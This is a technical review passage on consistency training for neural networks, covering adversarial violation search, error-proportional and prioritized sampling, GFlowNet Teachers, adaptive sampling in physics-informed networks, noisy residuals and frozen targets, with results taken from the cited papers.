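How useful a search is for training depends on whether fixing the violations it finds also fixes others. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, test this for paraphrases. They found that the paraphrases a language model answers worst tend to lie far from the original question in the model's activations, although the correlation was modest (0.36). Their method therefore has an inner step that looks for the largest change to the activations that doesn't raise the model's loss on the correct answer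 by more than a set amount, and an outer step that trains the model to give the correct answer despite this change.

The search never produces any text. Fu and Barez tested the method on 100 questions, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. They measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to GPT-4's, and took the worst result among the paraphrases. The method raised this worst-case rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit reached queries outside the search, but it was small, and the score measures answer quality rather than how well the answers agree.

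*UniGame* (2025) uses a similar scheme for a model that both interprets and generates images. A small network learns to alter the model's internal representation of an image to increase the model's loss. The model then trains on the original images, the current alterations and a store of difficult cases from earlier searches. To keep the cases plausible, *UniGame* limits the size of the alterations and uses a filter that compares images with text.

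For logical constraints, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) reviews methods that turn a rule into a differentiable penalty and search for violations by gradient ascent. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) searches for the worst violation within a small distance of each training example. It trains and verifies each network with the same rule, so its results don't show whether training on one rule also improves compliance with others.

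Control engineering offers the most direct evidence about violations that remain after such training. To prove that a controller is stable, such as one that balances a pendulum, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that falls along every path until the system reaches its target. A neural network can learn this function, but the proof requires the condition to hold at every state, just as coherence requires every constraint to hold. Engineers therefore alternate between searching for states that violate the condition and training the network on them.

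*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes three ways to search for states that violate the condition while the networks are held fixed. One follows gradients from many starting states, another trains a second network to generate violating states, and the third moves a swarm of candidates toward the worst states found so far, without using gradients. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) stops the first stage of training when fewer than 1% of the states it tests violate the condition and its store of violations has not grown for 100 rounds.

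Stopping there can leave small violations, as *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) warns about training of this kind. The paper's verification procedure divides the state space into parts and searches each one separately, which is more likely to find violations that the training search missed. *Hyperlyve* (2026) takes its violations from an exact verifier and moves each one to the worst nearby state before training on it. Its pendulum example has only a few state variables, so the use of exact verification there is weak evidence that it would work for networks with hundreds of inputs.

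The same division would work for masks. With 20 variables, fixing whether each of the first three is observed gives eight groups of 131,072 masks. After training, designers could run a fresh search in each group, starting from new masks and using a different search method, and keep the results out of training. They could also run the same searches, with the same number of evaluations, on a copy of the network saved before training to see how much the worst residuals had fallen. Minervini and Riedel ran a similar test, but they selected their pairs using the original networks. Repeating the selection with the retrained networks would have shown whether new contradictions had replaced the old ones.

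## Sampling queries in proportion to their error

Error-proportional sampling is a milder alternative to training only on the worst violations. In its simplest form, the probability of drawing constraint c is

q(c) = r(c)² / Σ r(c′)²

where the sum runs over all constraints. The squared residuals in the rain example were 0.039, 0.011 and 0.127, so this sampler would draw the sum rule 22% of the time, the rainy-day check 6% of the time and the dry-day check 72% of the time.

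### How the objective changes

Suppose training draws constraints this way and reduces their squared residuals without importance weights. Each step treats the sampling probabilities as fixed numbers, so the average gradient is

Σ q(c) · ∇r(c)² = Σ r(c)² · ∇r(c)² / Σ r(c)²

The product r² · ∇r² is half the gradient of r⁴, and the denominator only changes the size of the step. Training therefore follows the gradient of the average fourth power of the residual, as if it had drawn constraints uniformly and penalized r⁴ instead of r².

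The fourth power puts much more weight on rare, large violations than the square does. Suppose one network has a residual of 1 on a single mask out of 1,048,576 and zero on the rest, while another has a residual of 0.001 on all 1,048,576 masks. Their average squared residuals are almost equal, at about one in a million, but the average fourth power is nearly a million times larger for the first network.

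In the earlier example with residuals t and 3(t − 1), raising the power moves the solution toward the one that minimizes the worst error:

| Quantity that training minimizes | Best t | Error on first | Error on second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average square | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average cube | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Average fourth power | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Largest error | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

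Sampling in proportion to the size of the residual, rather than its square, gives the cube of that size. Designers can therefore use the exponent to set how far to move toward the worst case.

The sampler also inflates the training loss. In the rain example, it raises the average squared residual from 0.059 to 0.10 without any change in the network, so designers need a separate set of queries drawn from a fixed distribution to measure progress.

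Computing every residual is infeasible, so practical methods estimate them by storing old values, training a second network to generate high-error examples, or evaluating a random set of candidates.

### Prioritized experience replay

Storing old errors is common in reinforcement learning. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) trained a network to play Atari games using a memory of up to a million past moves. The error δ of a stored move is its one-step Q-learning error, which resembles a residual because it compares two estimates of the same future reward. The method works as follows:

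1. Store each new move with the highest priority so far, so that training will probably use it soon.
2. Draw move i with probability P(i) proportional to p_i^α, where p_i is the size of its last recorded error plus a small constant.
3. Multiply its update by (1/(N · P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored moves, and rescale the weights so that the largest is 1.
4. Record the move's new error as its priority.

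The exponent α controls how strongly the sampler favors errors, with α = 0 giving uniform sampling. The exponent β controls how much the importance weights correct for the change in sampling probabilities, with full correction at β = 1. Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 during training, because they expected bias to matter most near the end. Prioritized replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models.

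Recorded errors become outdated as the network changes. The method updates a move's priority only when it draws that move again, so a move whose error is small at first may go unused for a long time, even if the error later grows. A consistency sampler with a stored list of constraints would have the same problem, since fixing one answer can create contradictions elsewhere. Drawing part of each batch at random reduces this problem.

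Schaul and colleagues also tested a version that ranks all moves by error, largest first, and sets each move's priority to 1 divided by its rank. The largest error then gets the same priority no matter how large it is. This could help with the very large log residuals that tiny probabilities produce.

### Changing the loss instead of the sampler

In *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020) generalize the fourth-power result. They prove that prioritized replay with a squared loss has the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, as uniform sampling with a loss of power

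2 + α − αβ

With α = 2 and β = 0, the power is 4, as in the derivation above. With β = 1, it is 2 for any α, so the objective stays the same. With Schaul and colleagues' settings, the power starts at 2.36 and ends at 2.

In reinforcement learning, training on the error raised to a power above 2 biases the estimate. Suppose a move has a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns 0. The correct estimate is the mean, 0.1, which minimizes the average squared error. Minimizing the average of the error raised to the power 2.36 gives about 0.17, and using the fourth power gives 0.32, because higher powers put too much weight on the unusual outcome.

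A consistency loss avoids this bias if the network can satisfy every constraint, because there are no random outcomes to average. The bias can return if training estimates one side of a constraint by random sampling, for example when a sum has too many terms to compute. The noise in the estimate then produces large residuals even when the network is correct, so the sampler would keep selecting the noisiest constraints.

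With full correction, error-proportional sampling can still make training less noisy. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the least noisy way to follow a given expected gradient is to draw each example in proportion to the size of its gradient and then take steps of equal size. For a squared loss, this means sampling in proportion to the size of the error, not its square. In the example with residuals t and t − 1, uniform sampling at t = 0.1 gives a gradient of 0.2 or −1.8, with an average of −0.8 and a variance of 1. Drawing the second constraint 90% of the time and weighting the draws gives a gradient of 1 or −1. The average is still −0.8, but the variance falls to 0.36. The theorem concerns gradients with respect to the network's output. In a consistency loss, some residuals are more sensitive than others to the network's parameters, so the best probabilities would also depend on that sensitivity.

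Because of this equivalence, a special sampler may be unnecessary. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by comparing a corrected form of prioritized replay with a uniformly sampled loss that has the same expected gradient. They found no meaningful difference between the two on five simulated robot-control tasks. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, the unmodified algorithm scored 6,438, ordinary prioritized replay 5,629, the corrected sampler 7,856, and the uniform version 8,266. The improvement therefore came from the loss function, not from drawing high-error examples more often.

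The results were different on ten Atari games, where rewards can be rare. The corrected sampler beat ordinary prioritized replay on nine, by 53% on average, while the uniform version did worse than ordinary prioritized replay on six. Non-uniform sampling evidently helps when informative examples are rare.

Any test of error-proportional sampling for consistency training should therefore include uniform sampling with an r⁴ loss as a baseline. If the two methods work equally well, uniform sampling is enough, and it is simpler. They are likely to differ when a few queries have very large residuals, because a uniform sampler will rarely draw those queries, however heavily the loss penalizes them.

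### The Teacher

Replay can only revisit examples that training has already found. In *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) instead train a second network, the Teacher, to generate examples on which the first, the Student, has a high loss. Both are GFlowNets. The Student trains on the trajectory-balance loss with a known reward R(x). The Teacher generates the same kind of object, but its reward depends on the Student's errors.

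The Student's residual on a path is

δ = log [R(x) · P_B] − log [Z · P_F]

where P_F and P_B are the forward and backward probabilities of the path, and Z is the Student's estimate of the total reward. A positive δ means that the Student generates the path too rarely. The Teacher's reward for object x is

log R_T(x) = average of log(ε + w · δ²) + α · log R(x)

The average is over backward paths from x, and one sampled path is enough in practice. The weight w is 20 when δ is positive and 1 otherwise. So if the Student generates one object about seven times too rarely (δ = 2) and another about seven times too often (δ = −2), the Teacher's reward is about 20 times as large for the first. The last term makes the Teacher favor objects with a high reward from the original task. Its α is not the replay exponent used earlier. The small constant ε keeps the Teacher's reward positive when the Student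 has no error.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Choose whether to generate examples with the Student, with the Teacher or from a replay memory.
2. Compute the Student's residual on those examples, and the Teacher's reward from it.
3. Train the Student to reduce its squared residual.
4. Train the Teacher on the same examples, using its own reward.

Training mixed samples from the Student, the Teacher and replay in ratios of 1:1:0 for grid tasks, 3:1:2 for diffusion samplers and 2:1:3 for molecules and biological sequences. The Student's samples keep the training focused on what it currently generates, and the Teacher's samples add cases that the Student gets wrong.

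The Student's loss has no importance weights, so the Teacher shifts the objective toward large errors, but the ideal solution stays the same. Kim and colleagues prove that if the training distribution covers every path and both losses reach zero, the Student matches its target exactly. Under the same conditions, the Teacher generates objects in proportion to R(x)^α, or uniformly when α = 0.

### Modes found and overall error

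The first test used grids in which small high-reward regions lie behind low-reward walls. A sampler that mostly repeats what it already does can get stuck in a region of moderate reward in the middle. Kim and colleagues counted the high-reward positions, or *modes*, that each method found, and measured the average absolute difference between the sampler's probabilities and the correct ones. The table covers the smallest two-dimensional grid, with 128 positions per side, and the largest of their four main grids, with 32 positions along each of four dimensions. "On-policy" means the Student trains only on its own samples.

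| Training source | Modes on small grid (of 676) | Error on small grid (× 10⁻⁵) | Modes on largest grid (of 1,296) | Error on largest grid (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 645.4 | 2.20 | 16.6 | 1.635 |
| On-policy with 1% random steps | 555.2 | 3.59 | 24.2 | 1.634 |
| Reward-prioritized replay | 676.0 | 4.54 | 120.4 | 1.648 |
| Loss-prioritized replay | 669.0 | 4.88 | 46.6 | 1.639 |
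| Teacher | 676.0 | 2.13 | 246.6 | 1.634 |

On the largest grid, the Teacher found about 15 times as many modes as on-policy training and five times as many as loss-prioritized replay. The replay method ranked stored objects by the Teacher's reward, so the comparison suggests that generating new high-error objects is better than reusing old ones.

The error figures are less impressive. On the largest grid, the Teacher's error was about the same as on-policy training's, even though it found far more modes. On the small grid, loss-prioritized replay found slightly more modes but more than doubled the error, despite taking twice as many training steps. Kim and colleagues suggest that replay makes the distribution harder to fit because it keeps the Student from concentrating on a few modes. The Teacher avoided this increase in error, but another exploration method that rewards novelty had a lower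 error on the small grid, at 1.66. The Teacher's clearest advantage on both measures was on a two-dimensional grid with 256 positions per side, where it found 2,453 of 2,601 modes and reduced the error from 1.74 to 0.94.

Two further experiments tested the design of the Teacher's reward. Removing the extra weight on undersampled objects barely changed the number of modes and raised the error on the 256-position grid from 0.94 to 1.06. Mixing in the original reward had a much larger effect. On the largest of the four grids, raising α from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of modes from 246.6 to 85.6, because the Teacher spent less time exploring.

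The Teacher also worked with detailed balance, the one-step loss. On the same grid, it found 345.2 modes, compared with 6.8 for on-policy training and 17.2 for replaying individual high-error steps.

The Teacher's advantage didn't hold on every larger grid. On-policy training with occasional random steps did particularly well on a grid with 128 positions in each of four dimensions. Kim and colleagues think this is because high-reward positions form large clusters there, so a random step from one mode often reaches another. But on a grid with about 69 billion end points, the Teacher found 21.3 modes, while on-policy training with random steps found 11.3.

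### Diffusion samplers and molecules

The next tests used *diffusion samplers*, which turn a fixed starting point into a sample through many small random steps. One target was a mixture of 25 clusters in two dimensions, and the other, Manywell, was a 32-dimensional distribution with many separate peaks. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target's paths to the sampler's, calculated from the published bounds. This divergence averages over samples from the target, so it is large when the sampler misses a peak.

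| Training source | 25 clusters | Manywell |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 18.3 | 263.2 |
| Reward-prioritized replay | 12.1 | 214.9 |
| Loss-prioritized replay | 1.8 | 45.7 |
| Teacher with loss-prioritized replay | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Here the Teacher found more peaks and also improved the whole distribution. Prioritizing replay by the Student's loss also worked much better than prioritizing it by reward alone.

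Kim and colleagues also tested the Teacher on four generation tasks, two with small molecules, one with short DNA sequences and one with short RNA sequences. The Teacher found more modes than on-policy training on all four. The two replay methods performed about equally well on three tasks, but prioritizing by loss was clearly better on RNA, the largest. Mixing in the original reward with α = 0.5 improved the results on DNA but had hurt them on the grid, so how much the Teacher should favor high-reward objects evidently depends on the task.

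A Teacher may be unnecessary if the target has only one peak. In a very large space, the Teacher might also miss regions, so Kim and colleagues suggest using several. In *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, da Silva and colleagues say that exploration remains a problem for GFlowNets generally. Their method divides the objects into groups and draws a group more often when its estimated total reward is larger, while giving every group a small, equal share of the draws. They leave sampling groups by loss to future work.

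### A Teacher for probability queries

A Teacher could build a query one variable at a time, either assigning each variable an observed value or leaving it out, and then choose a constraint. Its reward would be the squared residual of the network being trained. If the Teacher always processes the variables in the same order, multiplying its choice probabilities gives the exact probability of the query. Designers could then use importance weights, or mix the Teacher's draws with a broad distribution and apply the density-ratio bound.

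Some parts of the Teacher's reward would have to change, such as the extra weight on positive residuals. A GFlowNet's known reward shows whether the Student generates an object too often or too rarely, but the sign of a consistency residual shows only which side of the equation is larger, not which side is wrong.

The deployment distribution p could replace the original reward. With the mixing exponent set to 1, the Teacher would draw constraints in proportion to p(c) · r(c)², and unweighted training would minimize the average of r⁴ under deployment. This would keep the Teacher away from contradictions that users are very unlikely to encounter. But the Teacher would also be less useful for finding violations that the deployment forecast missed, much as mixing in the reward reduced exploration on the grid.

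A simpler approach would use groups, as da Silva and colleagues do, but draw each group in proportion to its average squared residual. Masks over 100 variables could form 100 groups, one for each number of observed variables. If ten groups have an average squared residual of 0.09 and the other 90 have 0.01, the ten would receive half of all draws. The sampler needs only 100 running averages and can compute the probability of every query, but it can't distinguish a mask with high error from others of the same size.

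None of these studies trained a network on probability queries. The GFlowNet results support using a learned sampler to find large residuals, but much of the measured benefit came from discovering high-reward objects, which have no equivalent in a consistency loss without an anchor.

### Physics-informed neural networks

A *physics-informed neural network* is a closer parallel in one respect, because it also trains on an equation whose residual should be zero everywhere. The network takes a position and time and outputs a quantity such as temperature. Substituting its output into the governing differential equation gives a residual at each point. Training reduces the average squared residual at a sample of points, along with the network's errors at points where the starting and boundary values are known.

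Those known values help rule out trivial solutions, such as zero everywhere, which give zero residuals for many differential equations but don't match the starting values. These solutions are like the rain network that outputs 0.5 for every question.

*A comprehensive study of non-adaptive and residual-based adaptive sampling* (2022) compared ten ways of choosing the points in more than 6,000 training runs. One of its own methods, called RAD, periodically replaces all the points with new ones drawn with probability proportional to

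e(x)^k / average of e^k + c

where e(x) is the size of the residual at point x. With the default values k = 1 and c = 1, half the probability is uniform and the other half is proportional to the residual. A second method, RAR-D, keeps the existing points and adds new ones, with defaults of k = 2 and c = 0. The study found that both methods improved accuracy and needed fewer points.

Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022) obtained much less favorable results in *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling*. They argue that the correct solution must spread from the known starting and boundary values into the interior. If interior points settle on a trivial solution first, the residual becomes very large in a narrow strip between the two solutions and small on either side. In one experiment on an equation for material carried along by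 a flow, the average residual fell steadily while the error in the solution stayed flat.

Their method, R3, keeps a fixed number of points and updates them at every step:

1. Compute the size of the residual at each point and the average over all points.
2. Keep the points whose residuals are above the average.
3. Replace the rest with new points drawn uniformly.

Points collect where the residual remains large and leave once training has reduced it. The table shows each method's relative error in the solution when using 1,000 points, averaged over five runs. An error of 100% is as large as the solution itself. The two flow problems differ in flow speed, and the Allen–Cahn equation describes how materials separate.

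| How training chooses points | Flow, speed 30 | Flow, speed 50 | Allen–Cahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, fixed throughout | 107.5% | 108.7% | 69.4% |
| Uniform, redrawn at every step | 1.35% | 56.9% | 0.77% |
| Add the points with the largest residuals (RAR-G) | 2.66% | 43.1% | 25.1% |
| Resample in proportion to the residual (RAD) | 1.85% | 64.1% | 0.78% |
| Add points in proportion to the residual (RAR-D) | 32.0% | 75.3% | 51.6% |
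| Use only the largest residuals | 41.2% | 75.8% | 1.65% |
| R3 | 0.78% | 1.98% | 0.83% |

Redrawing points uniformly at every step gave the largest improvement on two of the three problems. Most adaptive methods did no better, and using only the largest residuals did worse on all three. Daw and colleagues explain that training on the maximum can make the network switch back and forth between peaks in the residual while forgetting what it learned elsewhere. R3 succeeded on the hard flow problem, where every other method in the table failed.

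These results don't show that RAD and RAR-D are poor methods in general. The comparison deliberately used few points, and the methods performed similarly with more than 10,000 points. Daw and colleagues also credit the version of RAD they tested to an earlier paper, so it may have lacked the uniform half.

### Newer comparisons

Recent work still supports adaptive sampling in some settings. *Adaptive Domain Decomposition for Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports that periodically resampling points by residual improved predictions. *Efficient Global-Local Fusion Sampling for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method called DAS-PINNs, which resembles the Teacher. Its generative network learns the distribution of the residual and supplies new points.

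*Stabilized Adaptive Loss and Residual-Based Collocation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) warns that adaptive sampling can improve the solution where residuals are high without correcting an imbalance between the equation's loss and the losses for initial and boundary values. Sampling queries in proportion to their error could likewise leave an imbalance between the consistency loss and the likelihood loss.

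von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) question many of the earlier comparisons in *PINNeval*. They point out that studies often change the sampler while leaving the architecture, optimizer and loss weights at simple defaults, so the results may not hold for a well-designed training procedure. In one recent study, for example, a new sampling rule came with a scheme for balancing the losses, but the study didn't test the older RAD sampler with that scheme. The improvement could have come from either change.

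von Bargen and colleagues also treat drawing more points in a region and giving its points more weight as two ways of achieving the same goal. This agrees with Fujimoto and colleagues' equivalence. A fair test of adaptive sampling should therefore include a weighted loss on uniform points, with the same computing budget and the rest of the training procedure well tuned.

### From points to masks

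Differential equations are an easier case for adaptive sampling than probability queries. The flow problems have only two inputs, position and time, and the residual usually varies smoothly. Some adaptive methods evaluate between 100,000 and a million candidate points to find where the residual is high, which is enough to cover two dimensions densely. A million candidates would cover almost none of the 2^100 masks over 100 variables, and changing a single observed variable can change the residual abruptly.

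The known values also provide more information in a well-posed problem, where a solution with zero residual that matches the starting and boundary values is the correct one. A consistency loss combined with a few data points may still allow many coherent but wrong answers, so reducing the largest residuals is less closely tied to accuracy.

R3 is nevertheless easy to adapt, because it needs neither gradients with respect to the query nor a second network. Training would keep a batch of 1,000 constraints, retain those with above-average residuals and redraw the rest uniformly. If one mask over 20 variables had a residual of 1 and all the others had a residual of zero, R3 would take about 1,050 steps on average to find it, the same as uniform sampling. R3 would then keep that mask in every batch until training had fixed the error, while uniform sampling would take about another 1,050 steps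 to draw it again. With 30 variables, first finding the mask would take about a million steps, so R3 would help mainly when large residuals are common enough for random draws to find them.

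## Computing cost and training stability

Selecting queries by their residuals uses computation that could have gone into more training. It can also make training unstable, because the residuals change as the network learns.

### The cost of scoring candidates

A training update runs the network forwards to compute a residual and backwards to compute the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so an update takes roughly as long as three forward passes per query. If the sampler scores ten candidates for each one it keeps, it adds ten forward passes, raising the total from 3 to 13. The selected query then has to be more than 13/3, or about 4.3, times as useful as a random one to justify the extra computation. A constraint needs several network outputs, but scoring and training both compute all of them, so the ratio stays the same.

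Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, use this cost model for neural networks in general. Their method scores a large random batch, draws a smaller batch in proportion to the scores, and applies importance weights so that the objective doesn't change. The benefit is a less noisy gradient. They measure it as the factor by which uniform sampling would have to enlarge its batch to get the same reduction in noise. With s for an example's score, their formula simplifies to

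gain = average of s² / (average of s)²

Selection speeds up training only when most candidates provide almost no training signal. Suppose the score is the size of the residual, and 10% of constraints have a residual of 1. If the rest have a residual of 0.1, the gain is about 3.0, so scoring ten candidates per query wastes computation. If the rest have a residual of 0.01, the gain is about 8.4, and selection makes training nearly twice as fast.

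Early in training, examples tend to have similar gradients, so selecting among them helps little. Katharopoulos and Fleuret therefore start with uniform sampling, use the batches already being processed to estimate how much selection would help, and start selecting examples once the estimate passes a threshold. On three tasks, this reduced training loss by up to a factor of ten in the same amount of time and cut test errors by 5% to 17%.

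### Cheaper selection

The sampler can spread the scoring computation over several updates. If training uses each selected query five times, the ten scoring passes add two per update, for a total of five passes. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), which uses physics-informed networks to solve fluid equations, keeps the same points for thousands of steps. According to the paper, reducing the residuals on even one set of points is hard, so frequent resampling doesn't lead to meaningful training.

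A replay memory needs no separate scoring step, because each update already computes the residual that it stores. But the stored residuals go out of date, and Katharopoulos and Fleuret point out that methods of this kind need many settings to manage old scores.

Another option is to predict the scores. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) trains a small network alongside the main one to estimate how important each example is. If running the small network takes 2% as much compute as running the main one, scoring ten candidates is equivalent to 0.2 forward passes of the main network, and training the small network adds another 0.06.

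| Method | Cost per training query, in forward passes | Gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 3 | 1 |
| Score ten, keep one | 13 | 4.3 |
| Score ten, keep one, train on it five times | 5 | 1.7 |
| Replay with stored residuals | 3 | 1 |
| Score ten with a small predictor | 3.26 | 1.1 |

Prediction saves the most computation when scoring requires a lot of it. In reinforcement learning for language models, measuring a problem's difficulty requires generating several answers to it. One standard method does this for a large pool of problems and discards those that the model always or never solves. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, instead estimate each problem's success rate from its past results. Their method performed about as well as the standard one with 21% as many generated answers. On a number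 puzzle, it trained 1.8 times as fast as uniform sampling.

Qu and colleagues keep a separate estimate for each problem, which works because training reuses the same problems. Most conditional queries never repeat, so a consistency sampler would need a predictor that generalizes across queries. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small predictor of this kind to choose training problems for language models.

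### Noisy residuals

Some constraints have too many terms to compute exactly. The sum rule over 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion, so training has to estimate the sum by sampling. The measured residual is then r + e, where r is the true residual and e is random noise. If the noise has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², the expected square is

E[(r + e)²] = r² + σ²

In the rain example, the network's direct answer for wet ground is 0.5, and the sum over rain and no rain gives 0.41. A sampler could estimate that sum by drawing "rain" 30% of the time and "no rain" 70% of the time, and using the network's probability of wet ground in each case, 0.9 or 0.2. The difference from 0.5 is then either 0.4 or −0.3. Its average is −0.09, which is the true difference, but its average square is 0.111 instead of 0.0081, so about 93% of the measured violation is sampling noise.

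Training on this loss harms the network, which can reduce the noise by moving 0.9 and 0.2 closer together and would then learn that rain has little effect on whether the ground is wet. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same extra variance term for reinforcement learning, where the term penalizes value estimates that vary between possible next states.

Noise can also make a search for the largest residual select the wrong constraint. Suppose 1,000 constraints have a true residual of zero, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured residual among them will be about 0.34. If one further constraint has a true residual of 0.2, the search will usually miss it and return one of the zero-residual constraints instead.

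When some constraints are noisier than others, error-proportional sampling keeps returning to the noisy ones. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, demonstrated this with five slot machines that have the same average payout but different amounts of randomness. Sampling by error favored the most random machine, although each of its payouts gave the least information about its average. They propose a different priority:

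priority = ½ · log(1 + reducible error / noise)

Here the reducible error is the part of the squared error that more learning could remove, and the noise is the rest. A reducible error of 0.01 gets a priority of 0.35 if the noise variance is 0.01, but only 0.005 if the noise variance is 1. On 57 Atari games, using this priority gave a higher median score than prioritizing by error. An otherwise identical agent that prioritized by error also did worse, so the improvement didn't come only from the ten prediction heads used to estimate the reducible error and the noise. The extra heads increased the time per iteration by 12% on a GPU and by 60% on a CPU.

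### Removing the bias with two estimates

A consistency loss can avoid the bias more directly. If training estimates the same residual twice with independent samples, the errors e₁ and e₂ are unrelated, so the expected product is

E[(r + e₁)(r + e₂)] = r²

In the rain example, the product is 0.16, −0.12 or 0.09, depending on the two draws, and its average is exactly 0.0081. Individual products can be negative, so they can't be used directly as sampling probabilities.

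*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) credits this method to Baird (1995) and calls it impractical for most reinforcement learning, where it requires observing two independent outcomes of the same action in the same situation. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) adds that recorded data can't supply such pairs, so the method needs a simulator. Consistency training doesn't have this problem, because the network itself generates the samples and can produce any number of them.

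The method requires estimates that are correct on average, but taking the logarithm of a sampled probability introduces bias. For example, if the sampled probability is 0.9 with a 30% chance and 0.2 with a 70% chance, its average is 0.41, but the average of its logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.31. Designers can avoid this bias by dividing the difference between the two sides of the constraint by the network's direct answer, which is not sampled. For small violations, this ratio is close to the log residual. Better still, they can use constraints that need no sampling, such as the product rule for one variable at a time.

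Even when every estimate is unbiased, the largest of many is probably too large, so the search should measure its chosen constraint again with new samples. In the example with 1,000 constraints, a second measurement of the apparent violation of 0.34 would usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2, which shows that most of the violation was noise.

### When both sides of a constraint move

An update can change both sides of the comparison in a consistency loss, whereas a likelihood loss compares the network with fixed data. Suppose each side's log probability is a separate adjustable number, and training takes a gradient step of size η on the squared difference between them. If only one side moves, the difference is multiplied by 1 − 2η. If both move, it is multiplied by 1 − 4η. With η = 0.6, each step shrinks the difference to a fifth of its size if one side moves, but overshoots and makes it 40%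 larger if both do.

In a real network, the same parameters produce both answers, so one side can change even when the gradient computation ignores it. A *frozen target* prevents this by using an older copy of the network to compute that side and training only the current network. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) describes the two usual ways of updating the copy in reinforcement learning: replacing it periodically or moving it a little toward the current network at each step. It notes that the practical evidence for both is strong but that theory doesn't fully explain why they stabilize training.

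Frozen targets slow learning because they come from an out-of-date copy of the network. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) reduces this delay by emphasizing examples on which the copy and the current network largely agree. The method raised the median peak score on a set of Atari games by 38% and took less than 4% more time. But a consistency sampler that followed the same rule might avoid the answers that are changing fastest, including those that most need correcting.

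The closest recent evidence on self-consistency comes from *flow maps*, networks that turn random noise into an image in one or a few jumps. A long jump should end in the same place as a small step followed by a shorter jump, so training penalizes the difference. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training*, Nath, Stanic and colleagues (2026) study losses whose target comes from the current network but is treated as a constant in the gradient. They prove that training reaches the correct answer if the steps are infinitely small. With steps of any fixed size, training can diverge even when the initial error is arbitrarily small.

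Their remedy is to divide each update by (R + c)^p, where R is the squared residual and c is a small constant. They prove that p of at least 0.5 keeps the updates bounded. The table shows how much images generated in one jump differ from real images, using a standard measure (lower is better).

| Exponent p | CIFAR-10 | Faces (FFHQ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.62 | 15.38 |
| 0.25 | 6.81 | 10.92 |
| 0.5 | 5.51 | 8.93 |
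| 0.75 | 5.46 | 8.67 |
| 1 | 5.61 | 10.11 |
| 1.5 | 6.32 | 20.25 |

Normalization roughly halved the score at the best setting, but too much of it made the results on faces worse than using none. The proofs apply to networks whose answers can be adjusted separately, so they don't fully cover real networks. Updates in flow maps can also grow because the target contains derivatives of the network. Constraints on yes-or-no variables don't contain these derivatives, but log residuals can still produce very large updates when a probability is close to zero, so normalization may help there too.

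Scaling down gradients for constraints with large residuals can cancel the effect of sampling those constraints more often. If training samples each constraint with probability proportional to r², where r is its residual, and then divides its gradient by r², the expected gradient is the same as under uniform sampling, apart from a constant factor. Designers who combine the two need to check how much emphasis on large residuals remains.

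### Coherence at the expense of good answers

A consistency loss doesn't depend on which side of a constraint is correct. Suppose a model's direct answer for the probability of wet ground is 0.5, while its other answers imply the correct value, 0.41. Moving both log probabilities by the same amount makes them meet at about 0.45, which improves the direct answer but makes the others worse.

*Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* reports an experiment in which the effect of the consistency penalty depended on which network it adjusted. The task was to judge which of two statistical models had produced a dataset. One network estimated the probability of each model given the data, and another estimated the probability of the data under each model. The first network was more accurate before consistency training. Adjusting only that network moved its estimates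 toward the second network's and made them more biased, while adjusting only the second network improved it. Frozen targets should therefore come from the more reliable estimates, as they do when a marginalization model learns from conditionals already fitted to data.

We often don't know which answers are more reliable, so training also needs to fix some answers independently of the others. *How to build a consistency model* (2025) fits a flow map to data for infinitesimally short jumps and uses self-consistency to extend it to longer ones. The correct map is the only minimizer of the combined loss. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, a data loss rules out the zero solution by fixing the network's values at a few chosen points.

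Training on a consistency loss alone can fail even when the loss has only one correct solution, as in the method of Mishra and colleagues with a known likelihood. Training with only their penalty tended to diverge or make no progress, because the untrained network's answers produced extreme residuals and exploding gradients. Adding the ordinary simulation loss stabilized training.

Starting the penalty late avoids the same problem. In their later work on data that arrive over time, Mishra and colleagues finish all the simulation training before they apply the penalty, so they don't need to adjust the balance between the two losses. PUMA's schedule serves a similar purpose by relying less on the network's confidence early in training.

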